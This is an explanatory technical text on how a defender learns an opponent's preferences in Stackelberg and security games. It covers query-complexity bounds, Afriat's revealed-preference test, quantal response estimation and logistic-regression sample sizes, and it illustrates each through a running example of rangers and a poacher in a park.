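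Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, showed that the corner-checking algorithm depends on four assumptions:

- every region is either empty or larger than a known minimum size;
- an indifferent opponent picks whichever option the algorithm needs;
- no more than m boundaries meet at one point;
- no two boundaries between options coincide.

The assumption about ties is especially hard to justify. At the coverage (0.4, 0.6, 0), the poacher is indifferent between A and B, and the rangers cannot make him choose the one that suits their algorithm. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore query a point slightly inside the corner. They prove that if the point is close enough to the corner, any best response there is also a best response at the corner. They also prove that some optimal strategy always lies at a corner of a region with positive volume,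 so the defender can ignore regions that are only a line or a point.

They also found a problem with precision. A binary search must continue until it can distinguish the boundary from the nearest end of the line, and the earlier analysis let the algorithm choose that end at random with unlimited precision. If the end lies extremely close to a second boundary, the search can take on the order of 2^L steps, or about a million for 20-bit payoffs. They fix this by drawing the random points from a grid. A coarser grid keeps the searches short but makes a point more likely to fall exactly on a boundary, in which case the algorithm may not finish.

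With probability at least 1 − δ, the new algorithm finds an optimal strategy after a number of queries that is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

n²·(m⁷·L·ln(1/δ) + C(m + n, m)).

This requires none of the four assumptions. But the guarantee is of little use for planning actual queries. For three actions on each side, ten-bit payoffs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 590,000 queries, though a few well-chosen ones can settle a game as small as the park.

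### Why security games are easier

In a security game, the defender's actions are the possible deployments of its teams, which quickly become too numerous to handle. Ten teams that each guard one of their own two targets have 1,024 possible deployments. But the attacker cares only about the coverage of each target, which 20 numbers can describe. Blum and colleagues therefore search the space of coverages, where the regions are still convex.

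They also found a better way to discover targets that have not yet been attacked. Their algorithm computes the best coverage as if the attacker could choose only among the targets seen so far, and leaves the others almost unguarded. If the attacker still picks a known target, the best defence overall also leads to an attack on a known target. If the attacker picks a new one, the algorithm has found a new region. In the park, a single query near (0.4, 0.6, 0) settles whether the poacher would ever go to C. If he ever would, he would go when C was unguarded and the team was making A and B as unattractive as possible.

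In this setting, a target's appeal to the attacker depends only on its own coverage and is greatest when that coverage is zero. The defender therefore knows where to look, and a hidden option like the one in the lower bound cannot arise. For n targets, Blum and colleagues need on the order of n^6.5·(ln(n/(εδ)) + L) queries to get within ε of the best defender payoff. They assume that the set of coverages under which the attacker picks a given target is either empty or contains a ball of radius 1/2^L. Without this assumption, the attacker might pick some target only under one exact coverage, which no search could be expected to find.

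Peng and colleagues reduced the bound to the order of n³·L by adapting their corner check to need only one query per region. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced it further, to n up to logarithmic factors. If L stays fixed, doubling the number of targets multiplies the bound of Blum and colleagues by about 90, that of Peng and colleagues by 8, and the newest bound by slightly more than 2.

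The improvement comes from considering only conservative coverages, which put no resources on targets that a best-responding attacker would not attack. Among these, the coverage that is best for the defender also minimises the attacker's payoff. The defender can therefore run a single search for that coverage instead of a separate search for each target.

The algorithm, CLINCH, repeatedly queries the centre of the coverages that are still possible. In the park it starts with (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the poacher attacks B. The best coverage must therefore give B at least 0.25, because with less the poacher could earn more at B than he does now. The next centre is about (0.19, 0.44, 0.19), where he attacks B again, so B needs at least 0.44. At the third, about (0.14, 0.58, 0.14), he attacks A, so A needs at least 0.14. The lower limits keep rising towards the best coverage, (0.4, 0.6, 0).

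CLINCH produces a defence without estimating the utility function. Rangers who have found (0.4, 0.6, 0) know that the poacher finds A and B equally attractive at that coverage, but not how quickly patrols deter him at either. If they gained a second team, they would have to query him again.

A query also takes longer in practice than in the mathematical model, because the defender must keep each coverage in place until the opponent has noticed it and responded. Blum and colleagues concede that this approach is questionable against terrorists, but consider it perfectly reasonable against smugglers, whom security services deal with routinely.

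The opponent must also respond to the present coverage rather than to its memory of earlier ones. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes what happens when the opponent is learning too. In fictitious play, for instance, the opponent chooses its best response to the average of the defender's past actions. After 100 days under one coverage and 10 under another, such a poacher would give the new coverage a weight of only 9 percent. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang proved that the number of rounds needed against fictitious play can grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy the defender wants. The number of rounds needed also depends on how the opponent learns. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli found games that require exponentially many rounds against learners who favour whatever has done best on average so far, but only polynomially many against learners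 who have nothing to gain from systematically swapping one option for another.

### Testing a record of past choices

A defender with only a record of past choices can still ask whether any utility function explains them. Economists have a precise answer for a buyer who spends a budget at changing prices. Suppose a poacher has 12 hours per trip to set snares in an eastern and a western valley. A snare takes 1 hour in the east and 2 in the west on the first trip, and the reverse on the second. The 12 hours are the poacher's budget, and the hours per snare are the prices.

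Suppose he sets 2 snares in the east and 5 in the west on the first trip, then 5 in the east and 2 in the west on the second. Each choice takes 12 hours. On the first trip he could have set the second trip's snares in 9 hours and had time for more, so he must prefer the first combination. On the second trip he could have set the first trip's snares in 9 hours, so he must prefer the second combination. No utility function that rises with the number of snares allows both preferences.

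The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that only appear over a chain of several choices. Afriat's theorem shows that a record satisfies the axiom exactly when some increasing utility function explains every choice in it. If p_t are the prices at time t and x_t is the combination chosen, this is also equivalent to the existence of numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that, for every pair of times s and t,

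u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t·p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the choice at time t, and λ_t is the value of a little more budget at that time. A computer can check these inequalities by linear programming. If they have a solution, the function

u(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t·p_t·(x − x_t)]

is one utility that explains the record. The requirement that utility increases excludes the function that is zero everywhere, which would otherwise pass every test.

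Passing the test may reveal very little about the poacher's preferences. Suppose he instead sets 8 snares in the east and 2 in the west, then 2 in the east and 8 in the west. Each combination would have taken 18 hours on the other trip, which is more time than he had, so he never turned down one for the other. Afriat's inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 6λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 6λ₂. With both λs equal to 1, u₁ − u₂ can be anything from −6 to 6, so we cannot tell which combination he prefers. The test is informative only if the hours needed per snare vary in a way that leads him to reject combinations he had time to set.

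*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) applies the theorem to an adversary. A drone varies its manoeuvres, which take the place of prices, and observes how an enemy radar responds. If the inequalities have a solution, the drone's operators conclude that the radar behaves as if it maximised a utility, and they obtain a set of candidate utilities. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) explains that any increasing transformation of a candidate fits the responses equally well, so the estimate ranks the radar's options but doesn't measure how strongly it prefers one to another. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) adds that whenever some increasing utility explains a finite record, a continuous and concave one does too, so the record can never show that the true utility has some other shape. Later work, reviewed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and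 Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), extends the theorem to nonlinear budgets and to certain games in which several players respond to each other.

A defender with a set of candidate utilities still needs a single prediction. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) show how to choose one for games whose payoffs are linear in known features. The predicted behaviour must have no more regret than the observed behaviour under any weighting of those features, where regret is the most that any player could have gained by systematically changing its actions. Of the predictions that meet this condition, they choose the most random, meaning the one with the highest entropy. They prove that this choice minimises the worst-case logarithmic loss, a measure of how badly a prediction fits the true behaviour. This handles the ambiguity cautiously, but it does not identify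 which candidate utility is true.

### Payoffs behind mixed play

An opponent in a Nash equilibrium can reveal more than an opponent that always picks the same target, because it mixes only between options that are equally good for it. Each additional option it uses therefore gives the defender an equation instead of an inequality. This is why the bound of Barbara and colleagues requires every option in use to have a minimum probability ρ.

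For ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the defender needs about 300 observations to find out which options are in use. An option that appears 1 percent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of never appearing in 300 observations.

Barbara and colleagues' estimation method counts how often each player uses each action, treats these frequencies as the true strategies, and returns every payoff matrix for which those strategies form an equilibrium. Linear inequalities describe this set. They prove that the method needs no more observations than their lower bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The rate is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

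They also consider players who come within α of their best payoff instead of reaching it exactly. The minimum probability is then no longer necessary, because the tolerance absorbs the effect of rare actions. If α is 0.2 and a player with two actions uses one of them 5 percent of the time, that action could be worse than the other by up to 0.2/0.05 = 4. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so they can never differ by more than 2, and the rare action places no limit on how bad it is. For small ε, the number of observations needed is of the order of

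(n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²·α).

When α is 0.01, this number is a hundred times the corresponding term for exact equilibrium, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero.

### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

An observer can determine the preferences of even a perfectly optimal chooser if its choices include enough close calls. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing which answer is right. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the person deciding weighs the two.

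The same reasoning applies to a poacher who looks for fresh tyre tracks before entering a valley. Let q be the probability, given what he sees, that the valley has no patrol. His loss is c if he goes in when there is a patrol, and 1 − c if he stays out when there is none. His expected loss is (1 − q)·c if he goes in and q·(1 − c) if he stays out, so going in is at least as good exactly when q ≥ c. A poacher with c = 0.7 goes in when he is at least 70 percent sure that the valley has no patrol, and the rangers can estimate c by finding the value of q at which his decision changes.

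To estimate c to within ε, the rangers need at least one decision with q just below c and one with q just above it. Suppose that q falls within ε of c with a probability of at least p_c·ε on each side, where p_c measures how common such close calls are. The chance that N decisions include none on a given side is at most exp(−N·p_c·ε). Adding the chances for both sides shows that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

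decisions are enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions suffice for ε = δ = 0.05. If close calls are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. And if the poacher can always see from a ridge whether a patrol is there, q is always 0 or 1, and no number of decisions reveals c.

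The same calculation shows how much a defender gains by choosing the situations itself. For an ε of 0.001, the formula requires 3,689 decisions if q is spread evenly, but rangers who could set q freely would need only nine steps of binary search. The calculation also applies to a logbook of coverages divided between A and B, with the boundary at 0.4 in place of c. If the rangers kept A's coverage between 0.1 and 0.3 for ten years, the poacher would attack A every time, and the rangers would learn only that the boundary is above 0.3.

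The analysis requires the observer to know q for every decision, so a defender would have to know what the opponent saw and what it concluded. This is a demanding condition because the opponent has every reason to hide both. Laidlaw and Russell relax the assumption that the chooser uses all the evidence. If the rangers know that the poacher looks at tyre tracks but not lights, they can recalculate q from the tracks alone, and the same formula holds. If they do not know which signs he uses, they may still be able to estimate c under an additional smoothness condition, but the number of decisions in the guarantee then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

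## Why can an opponent that makes errors be easier to learn from?

With only one patrol team in the park, a best-responding poacher never sets a snare at C, so the rangers cannot learn how much patrols there would deter him. A poacher who follows quantal response sets about 18 percent of his snares at C under the coverage (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Those snares reduce his utility somewhat, but the rangers can use them to compare C with the other targets.

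The snares also show how much targets differ in utility, because the utility gap between two targets equals the log ratio of their attack frequencies divided by β. With β = 1, a target with twice as many snares as another is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more to the poacher. A poacher who always best-responded would reveal only which of the two is better.

This calculation is only as accurate as the quantal response formula. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates a theorem of Luce that the formula can describe someone's choices if and only if that person picks every available option at least occasionally and follows Luce's rule, which says that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. For example, the poacher's odds of choosing A over B, about 1.1 to 1, would have to stay the same if a flood closed C.

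An agent that makes errors can reveal far more about its reward function than a perfectly rational one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) construct decisions between two options in which a perfectly rational agent behaves the same way under every reward function the observer considers possible, so watching it reveals nothing about which is true. An agent that follows quantal response chooses in different proportions under each candidate, so an observer who knew the proportions exactly could identify the true reward function, however many candidates there were. A real observer has only a finite record of choices and cannot separate candidates whose proportions are nearly equal.

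### Recovering the weights from three coverages

Haghtalab and colleagues turn the log ratios into an explicit formula for the weights, with β = 1 and the constant for one reference target set to 0. Take C as the reference target, and call the three coverages p, q and r. Let L_p be the log ratio between the attack frequencies at target t and at C under coverage p. Then

w_t·p_t + c_t = L_p + w_C·p_C.

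Subtracting the same equation for q removes c_t:

w_t·(p_t − q_t) = L_p − L_q + w_C·(p_C − q_C).

The pair p and r gives another equation of this form. Eliminating w_t from the two leaves

w_C = [(p_t − r_t)·(L_p − L_q) − (p_t − q_t)·(L_p − L_r)] / D,

where D = (p_t − q_t)·(p_C − r_C) − (p_C − q_C)·(p_t − r_t).

Suppose the rangers have used the following coverages for long enough to know the attack frequencies exactly.

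| Name | Coverage (A, B, C) | Attack probabilities | Log ratio, A to C | Log ratio, B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.43, 0.39, 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| q | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.17, 0.70, 0.13 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| r | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.20, 0.73, 0.07 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

With t = A, D is (−0.3)·(−0.3) − 0·(−0.1) = 0.09, and the other weights follow by substitution:

- w_C = [(−0.1)·0.6 − (−0.3)·(−0.1)] / 0.09 = −1
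- w_A = (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.2 − 0.5) = −2
- c_A = 0.9 + (−1)·0.3 − (−2)·0.2 = 1
- w_B = (0.8 − 1.7) / (0.5 − 0.2) = −3
- c_B = 0.8 + (−1)·0.3 − (−3)·0.5 = 2

The rangers now have all five weights, including the effect of patrols at C.

A real record contains sampling error. Suppose the rangers find 1,000 snares under each coverage, in the expected proportions except that under r, C has 81 snares instead of 73 and B has eight fewer. A deviation this size is ordinary, but it lowers L_r from 1.0 to 0.9 and moves the estimate of w_C from −1 to −0.65. With 1,000 snares per coverage, the standard error of w_C is about 0.5. To reduce it to 0.1, the rangers would need to find about 26,000 snares per coverage.

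The formula also does not use all the data. It calculates w_C by comparing A with C, although comparing B with C gives another estimate of the same weight. A maximum likelihood estimate uses both comparisons and is therefore more accurate in large samples, but the explicit formula makes it easier to prove how many observations are enough.

### How different the coverages must be

Dividing by D magnifies errors when D is small. If we plot the three coverages as points, with coverage of A on one axis and coverage of C on the other, the absolute value of D is twice the area of the triangle they form. D is zero when the points lie on a line, for instance because the rangers always cover C half as much as A.

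The guarantee that Haghtalab and colleagues prove therefore depends on how different the coverages are. Let κ be the smallest size of D for any target compared with the reference target (the paper writes λ for this quantity). Let ν be the smallest difference between any two of the coverages at any target other than the reference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated utility of every target is within ε of the truth at every coverage if the number of attacks observed under each of the three coverages is of the order of

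ln(n/δ) / (ρ·ε²·κ²·ν²).

The smallest choice probability ρ matters because the formula uses logarithms. An error of 0.01 in an attack frequency changes its logarithm by about 0.02 if the frequency is 0.43, but by about 0.13 if it is 0.07. The least-attacked target therefore limits the accuracy of the whole estimate.

For the park, κ is 0.09 and ν is 0.1. With the constants from the proof, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05 would require about five trillion snares per coverage. The usual normal approximation gives between 100,000 and 200,000. The theorem helps show what makes the problem harder, but a ranger service could not use it to plan a survey.

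In their simulations, Haghtalab and colleagues drew 50 random sets of attacker weights and, for each, 20 sets of three coverages that differed by at least 0.12. The defender had three resources to distribute. They tested each estimate on 1,000 random coverages. Keeping prediction errors within 0.02 took at least 2,000 attacks per coverage, or at least 6,000 across all three. In an area where rangers find a thousand snares a year, collecting that many observations would take at least six years, and the poachers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

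Haghtalab and colleagues regard the conditions on κ and ν as very mild, because coverages picked at random almost always satisfy them to some degree. But in their simulations of games with eight targets, picking the coverages at random instead of making them deliberately different reduced the average product κ·ν by a factor of about 11. Since the bound depends on the square of this product, it would rise about 120-fold. The prediction error also fell much more slowly with random coverages.

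They found the same pattern in two sets of experiments in which people played the attacker. One set had 22 games with 8 targets each, and the other had 8 games with about 25 targets each. Each game had five coverages and only 30 to 50 recorded attacks. For every game, they estimated the weights once from the three coverages with the largest κ·ν and once from the three with the smallest, then compared how well the two estimates fitted the attacks under all five coverages. The estimate from the well-separated coverages, those with the largest κ·ν, fitted better in 19 of the 22 games and in 7 of the 8. The paper reports no significance test because the data were limited. If either estimate had been equally likely to fit better in each game, a result of 19 or more out of 22 would occur about once in 2,300 attempts.

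For rangers with historical records, they recommend dividing the data into a few coverages with many attacks each. Any three sufficiently different coverages are enough, including ones that look good on present evidence, so the rangers need not leave animals unguarded just to learn. The method also works for utilities that are nonlinear in the coverage, but these require more than three coverages.

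### General games

In a general Stackelberg game where the defender has m actions, the defender needs the opponent's exact choice probabilities under m linearly independent defender strategies. Wu and colleagues prove that m strategies are enough, regardless of the number of options, n, the opponent has.

With sampled choices instead of exact probabilities, the number of observations needed is of the order of

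m·ln(mn/δ) / (ρ·ε²)

for an average error of ε/β in the opponent's payoffs, after removing the constants that do not affect its behaviour. Apart from the logarithm and any change in ρ, this number grows in proportion to m, whereas learning the defender's best strategy against a best-responding opponent can take a number of queries that grows exponentially. The bound does not contain κ or ν, because the defender chooses its strategies itself and can make them as different as possible.

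The algorithm, PURE, takes its name from the pure strategies it uses, each of which consists of a single action without randomisation:

1. Play each of the m actions equally often and record the opponent's responses.
2. Calculate how often the opponent chose each option in response to each action.
3. Find the payoffs that make these responses most probable. For each defender action, this amounts to dividing the logarithms of the frequencies by β.

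Randomised strategies would require an extra step that can magnify errors. Suppose the defender has two actions and plays them with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and then (0.4, 0.6). To recover a utility gap under its first action alone, it must triple the gap observed under (0.6, 0.4) and subtract twice the gap observed under (0.4, 0.6). If each observed gap is off by 0.1, the result can be off by 0.5. Wu and colleagues add that opponents may misjudge the probabilities in a randomised strategy, and that a government or a company often can't keep changing its policies or prices.

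In the park, PURE would mean sending the team to A every day for one period, then to B, then to C. The rangers could estimate w_C from about a seventh as many snares as they would need for the same accuracy under the coverages p, q and r. Meanwhile, 91 to 96 percent of attacks would succeed, compared with 66 to 82 percent under p, q and r.

Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a defender needs to know about an option that a best-responding opponent would never use. The opponent gets 1 from its good option and 0.9 from its bad one, whatever the defender does. If the opponent always picks the good option, the defender does slightly better with its second action, getting 1.1 instead of 0.9. But if the opponent picks the bad option, the defender gets 100 from its first action and −99 from its second. With β = 8, the opponent picks the bad option 31 percent of the time, so the defender's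 expected payoff is about 32 from the first action and −30 from the second.

The practical value of the bound depends on ρ. Wu and colleagues say that ρ is of the order of 1/n for typical opponents, so an opponent with ten options would choose even its least favourite about 10 percent of the time. But this assumes β is constant, and so may leave out a large factor. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and β = 7.6, the estimate from experiments with people, one option can be almost 2,000 times less likely than another.

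Wu and colleagues tested PURE on random games, five for each setting. By default, both sides had ten actions and β was 8, so there were 90 numbers to estimate. The tests of different game sizes used ten million observed choices per game, as many as a ranger service that finds a thousand snares a year would collect in ten thousand years.

In these tests, the error grew almost linearly with m. Wu and colleagues say this is exactly what their theorem predicts, but with a fixed number of observations, the formula implies that the error grows with the square root of m, which is slower than the growth they measured.

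They also compared PURE with learning from 100 to 10,000 randomly chosen strategies, with fewer observations of each. PURE was much more accurate, especially for low β. They attribute this to its more precise frequencies, but random mixtures of ten actions also reveal less about each action, because they rarely come close to any single action and so resemble each other. In security games, estimating only each target's slope and intercept reduced the error faster than estimating every payoff separately.

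### When errors stop helping

An opponent's choices reveal nothing about its utilities when β = 0, and little more than which option is best when β is very high. A calculation for two options shows which β between these extremes is most informative.

Let Δ be the utility gap between the options. The opponent picks the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β·Δ)). After N choices, the defender can estimate Δ as the log ratio of the two frequencies divided by β. The standard error of this estimate is approximately

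1 / (β·√(N·p·(1 − p))).

A higher β reduces this error because the same gap has a larger effect on the choices. But the opponent also picks the worse option less often, which makes p·(1 − p) smaller and increases the error. For a given Δ, the error is smallest when β·Δ is about 2.4. The table shows how many choices a defender who knows β needs to observe for a standard error of 10 percent of Δ.

| β·Δ | Better option chosen | Choices needed |
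|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 350 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4,700 |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 3.5 million |

The defender needs about 7 times as many choices at 0.5 as at 2.4, and about 20 times as many at 8. The approximation underestimates the number needed at 8, because the opponent would pick the worse option only 1.6 times on average in 4,700 choices. In about a fifth of such records it would never do so, and the estimated gap would be infinite.

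The β of 7.6 measured in people is close to ideal for a gap of about a third of the payoff range, since 2.4/7.6 ≈ 0.32. If the gap were as wide as the whole range, the defender would need about 15 times as many choices as with an ideal β. So the same opponent can be easy to learn from when its options are fairly similar and hard to learn from when one is far better than the others.

Wu and colleagues proved a bound with a similar shape. For a fixed error in the payoffs, the number of observations is proportional to 1/(ρ·β²), which for two options is smallest at about β·Δ = 2.2. In their experiments, the estimates for low β improved slowly, and those for high β varied more at the start. They therefore designed a variant, PURE-Exp, for opponents who respond to some defender action in almost the same way every time. It replaces that action with an equal mixture of the action and a random strategy,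 then starts counting again. This helped with opponents of fairly high β, but the results still got worse as β rose further.

Chan and colleagues found an intermediate optimum in a different task, where agents moved through random ten-state environments and the observer had 64 candidate reward functions. After 30 steps, the observer inferred the true function better from an agent with β = 10 than from a perfectly rational one. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

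They also found that systematic errors can be informative. In a simulated traffic merge, a driver planning seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate reward functions, so the observer gained only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats needed to identify one of four equally likely candidates. A driver planning three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed and merged normally if not, which gave the observer 0.70 nats. In both experiments, the observer knew what kind of error the agent was making and how strong it was.

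A defender can choose the situations in which it observes its opponent, though not the opponent's β. For a fixed β, the standard error of Δ is lowest when the opponent is indifferent, because p·(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. But to estimate a slope such as w_C, the defender also needs large differences in coverage, which can move the opponent away from indifference.

Fisher information takes both considerations into account. It measures how much we can expect to learn about the unknown weights from one observed choice, and for the gap between two options it equals β²·p·(1 − p). Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, update the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights after every round, then choose the defender action with the most Fisher information under that estimate. They prove that the estimates converge to the true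 weights. A second version of their method also accounts for the defender's loss from each action, and in simulations it reached the defender's best strategy faster than methods without deliberate exploration.

Their opponent chooses from a continuous range of actions. In the park, the rangers can learn about at most two combinations of the five weights from responses to a single coverage. To use this method, they would therefore have to assess each new coverage together with the data they already had.

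### Learning without exact frequencies

All of these estimates convert frequencies into utilities, which requires a known β to fix the scale. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors can reveal preferences even if the observer ignores the frequencies. The observer is a moderator, such as a route-guidance service, that privately suggests an action to each of several agents. The agents know the probabilities behind the suggestions, so each suggestion changes what the agent receiving it expects the others to do. The moderator sees whether the agents follow the suggestions.

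Alanqary and colleagues use a modified quantal response model. An agent may switch from the suggested action to any action that is at least as good for it, and is more likely to switch when the gain is larger, but it never switches to a worse action. The moderator does not know β, so it records only which switches occur. An action is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In almost all games without such actions, this record determines each agent's payoffs up to scale and to constants that do not affect its choices, while best responses do not always determine them.

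In a game where an agent has four actions and its rival has two, the agent has eight payoffs. Three of these numbers are only a scale and two constants, so five matter. As the rival's probability of playing its first action rises from 0 to 1, a best-responding agent changes its action at most three times. The moderator therefore learns at most three switching points, which are not enough to determine five numbers. With error-prone agents, the moderator can find the point of indifference for each of the six pairs of actions, even if a third action is better than both.

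The moderator uses binary search to find a point of indifference. Suppose that by switching from action a to action b, an agent gains 2 if its rival turns left and loses 1 if the rival turns right. The agent will sometimes switch if it thinks the probability that the rival turns left is at least 1/3. The moderator can find this threshold by varying the probability through its suggestions, and the threshold shows that the gain is twice the loss. Repeating the search for other pairs of actions and other behaviour by the rivals gives the remaining ratios.

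The number of suggestion schemes the moderator has to try grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. For each scheme, it must wait long enough to be confident that a missing switch would have occurred if the agent were willing to make it. If an agent has k actions and its payoffs differ by at most G, this takes up to

k·exp(β·G)·ln(1/δ)

observations. With k = 3, G = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is 24 observations for β = 1 and about 27,000 for β = 8.

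In this model, learning is easiest at β = 0. The agent is equally likely to pick any action at least as good as the suggested one, so the moderator soon sees all of them. Under ordinary quantal response, an agent with β = 0 would be just as likely to pick worse actions, so the moderator would learn nothing.

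## How many choices are needed to estimate a linear utility function?

If an opponent follows quantal response, a defender needs to observe a number of choices roughly proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted error in them. The calculation is simplest when the opponent picks between two options at a time and the defender knows β, which we can then set to 1.

Suppose a poacher decides between two valleys every night, and the pair differs from night to night. The rangers know d features of each valley, such as its coverage, its animal density and its distance from the road, and the snares show which valley he picked. If the valleys have features φ₁ and φ₂, he picks the first with probability

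exp(θ·φ₁) / (exp(θ·φ₁) + exp(θ·φ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x)), where x = φ₁ − φ₂.

This is the formula for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The input is the difference between the two valleys' features, so the rangers can estimate θ with any statistics package.

### From the likelihood to the d/N rate

Let y_i be 1 if the poacher picks the first valley on night i and 0 if he picks the second, and let p_i be the probability that the weights θ give to the first. The log-likelihood of N nights is

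ℓ(θ) = Σ_i [y_i·(θ·x_i) − ln(1 + exp(θ·x_i))],

and its gradient is

Σ_i (y_i − p_i)·x_i.

The maximum likelihood estimate makes this gradient zero. The matrix of second derivatives is

−Σ_i p_i·(1 − p_i)·x_i·x_iᵀ,

where x_i·x_iᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of x_i. The log-likelihood therefore never curves upwards, and the more sharply it curves downwards at its maximum, the more precise the estimate.

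If the two options differ in a single feature, by one unit every night, the curvature is N·p·(1 − p). Its inverse square root, 1/√(N·p·(1 − p)), is the standard error given earlier for the utility gap between two options.

The general rate follows from the same two quantities. Near the true weights, the log-likelihood is almost a parabola, so the error of the estimate is approximately the gradient at the true weights divided by the curvature. That gradient averages zero, because y_i averages p_i. Its variance equals the curvature, because the variance of y_i is p_i·(1 − p_i). If J is the average of p·(1 − p)·x·xᵀ, which is the Fisher information from one choice, then the expected squared error of the weights is approximately

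tr(J⁻¹) / N,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries.

Suppose there are 10 features, and the differences between valleys are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 in each feature. If the choices are nearly even, p·(1 − p) is about 1/4, J is a quarter of the identity matrix, and the expected squared error is

4d / N = 40 / N.

With 1,000 choices this is 0.04, so the root-mean-square error of the whole weight vector is 0.2. With 20 features, the rangers would need 2,000 choices for the same error. In the park, estimating only five weights took far more snares than this, mainly because the rangers' coverages differed by just a few tenths.

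An error of 0.2 is large relative to the weights when choices are nearly even, because choices are nearly even only if the weights are small. If each of the ten weights is 0.1, the weight vector has a length of 0.32, and the poacher picks the better valley about 58 percent of the time when the utility gap is of typical size. The error is then 63 percent of the vector's length, and reducing it to 10 percent would take 40,000 choices. The error matters less for predicting choices, because the estimated utility gap for a typical new pair is off by about 0.2, which changes the predicted probability by only 5 percentage points.

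### Why no unbiased method can do better

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible records equals the true value. The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of any such estimator. For a single weight, let T be the estimate and s the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true weight. If the true weight rose slightly, the average of T would have to rise by the same amount. The formula for T stays the same, so this rise can come only from changes in how probable each record is, and s measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes. It follows that the covariance between T and s is exactly 1. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

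variance of T ≥ 1 / (variance of s) = 1 / (N·J).

With several weights, the corresponding limit on the expected squared error is tr(J⁻¹)/N, which is what maximum likelihood achieves in large samples.

A biased estimator can be more accurate for particular weights. If a poacher's ten weights were 0.1 each, rangers who always estimated every weight as zero would have a total squared error of 0.1. With fewer than about 400 choices, their estimate would be more accurate than the maximum likelihood estimate.

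But no estimator, biased or unbiased, can beat this rate for every possible poacher. Li and Xu (2026) prove this in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* for opponents whose utility gaps stay below a fixed limit. Let W be the average of x·xᵀ over the recorded pairs. Once N passes a threshold, for every estimator there are true weights that make its squared error at least tr(W⁻¹)/(16N) with probability at least 1/15. In the example with ten features and 1,000 choices, this bound is about 0.0006, far below the earlier figure of 0.04, so the theorem confirms the rate but doesn't give a realistic estimate of the error.

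### Records that are too short

The maximum likelihood estimate may not exist. If some weight vector predicts every recorded choice correctly, scaling it up always makes the record more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Statisticians call such a record separable.

Short records are often separable by chance. If a poacher picks at random between valleys with ten features, the probability that his choices are separable is 1/2 for 20 choices and about 1 in 1,900 for 40, according to a counting formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Separable records are more likely when the poacher has strong preferences, because he rarely picks the valley he likes less.

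Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, found how many choices are enough when the feature differences follow a standard normal distribution. If the weight vector has a length R of about 3 or more, the estimate exists with probability at least 1 − δ when N is at least of the order of

R·(d + ln(1/δ)).

They also proved that the rangers cannot manage with substantially fewer.

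Rangers with a separable record can still get a finite estimate by limiting the length of the weight vector or by using Firth's correction, which adds a term to the likelihood. Li and Xu warn that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the limit or the added term. If all ten snares were in the valley with more animals, the rangers could conclude that the poacher prefers places with more animals, but any figure for the strength of that preference would come from their own assumption.

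### A guarantee for a finite record

The 4d/N formula is an approximation for large N. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that holds for any N. They study how developers of language models learn what people want from comparisons between answers, but the choice model is the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

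‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C·√[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²·N) + λ·B²].

The quantities in this bound are as follows:

- C is a constant that does not depend on the problem.
- B is the greatest length the weight vector can have. The rangers must fix it in advance, and the estimator searches only among weight vectors up to this length whose entries sum to zero.
- λ is a small positive number that is needed when the recorded pairs leave some combination of weights undetermined. Otherwise it can be 0.
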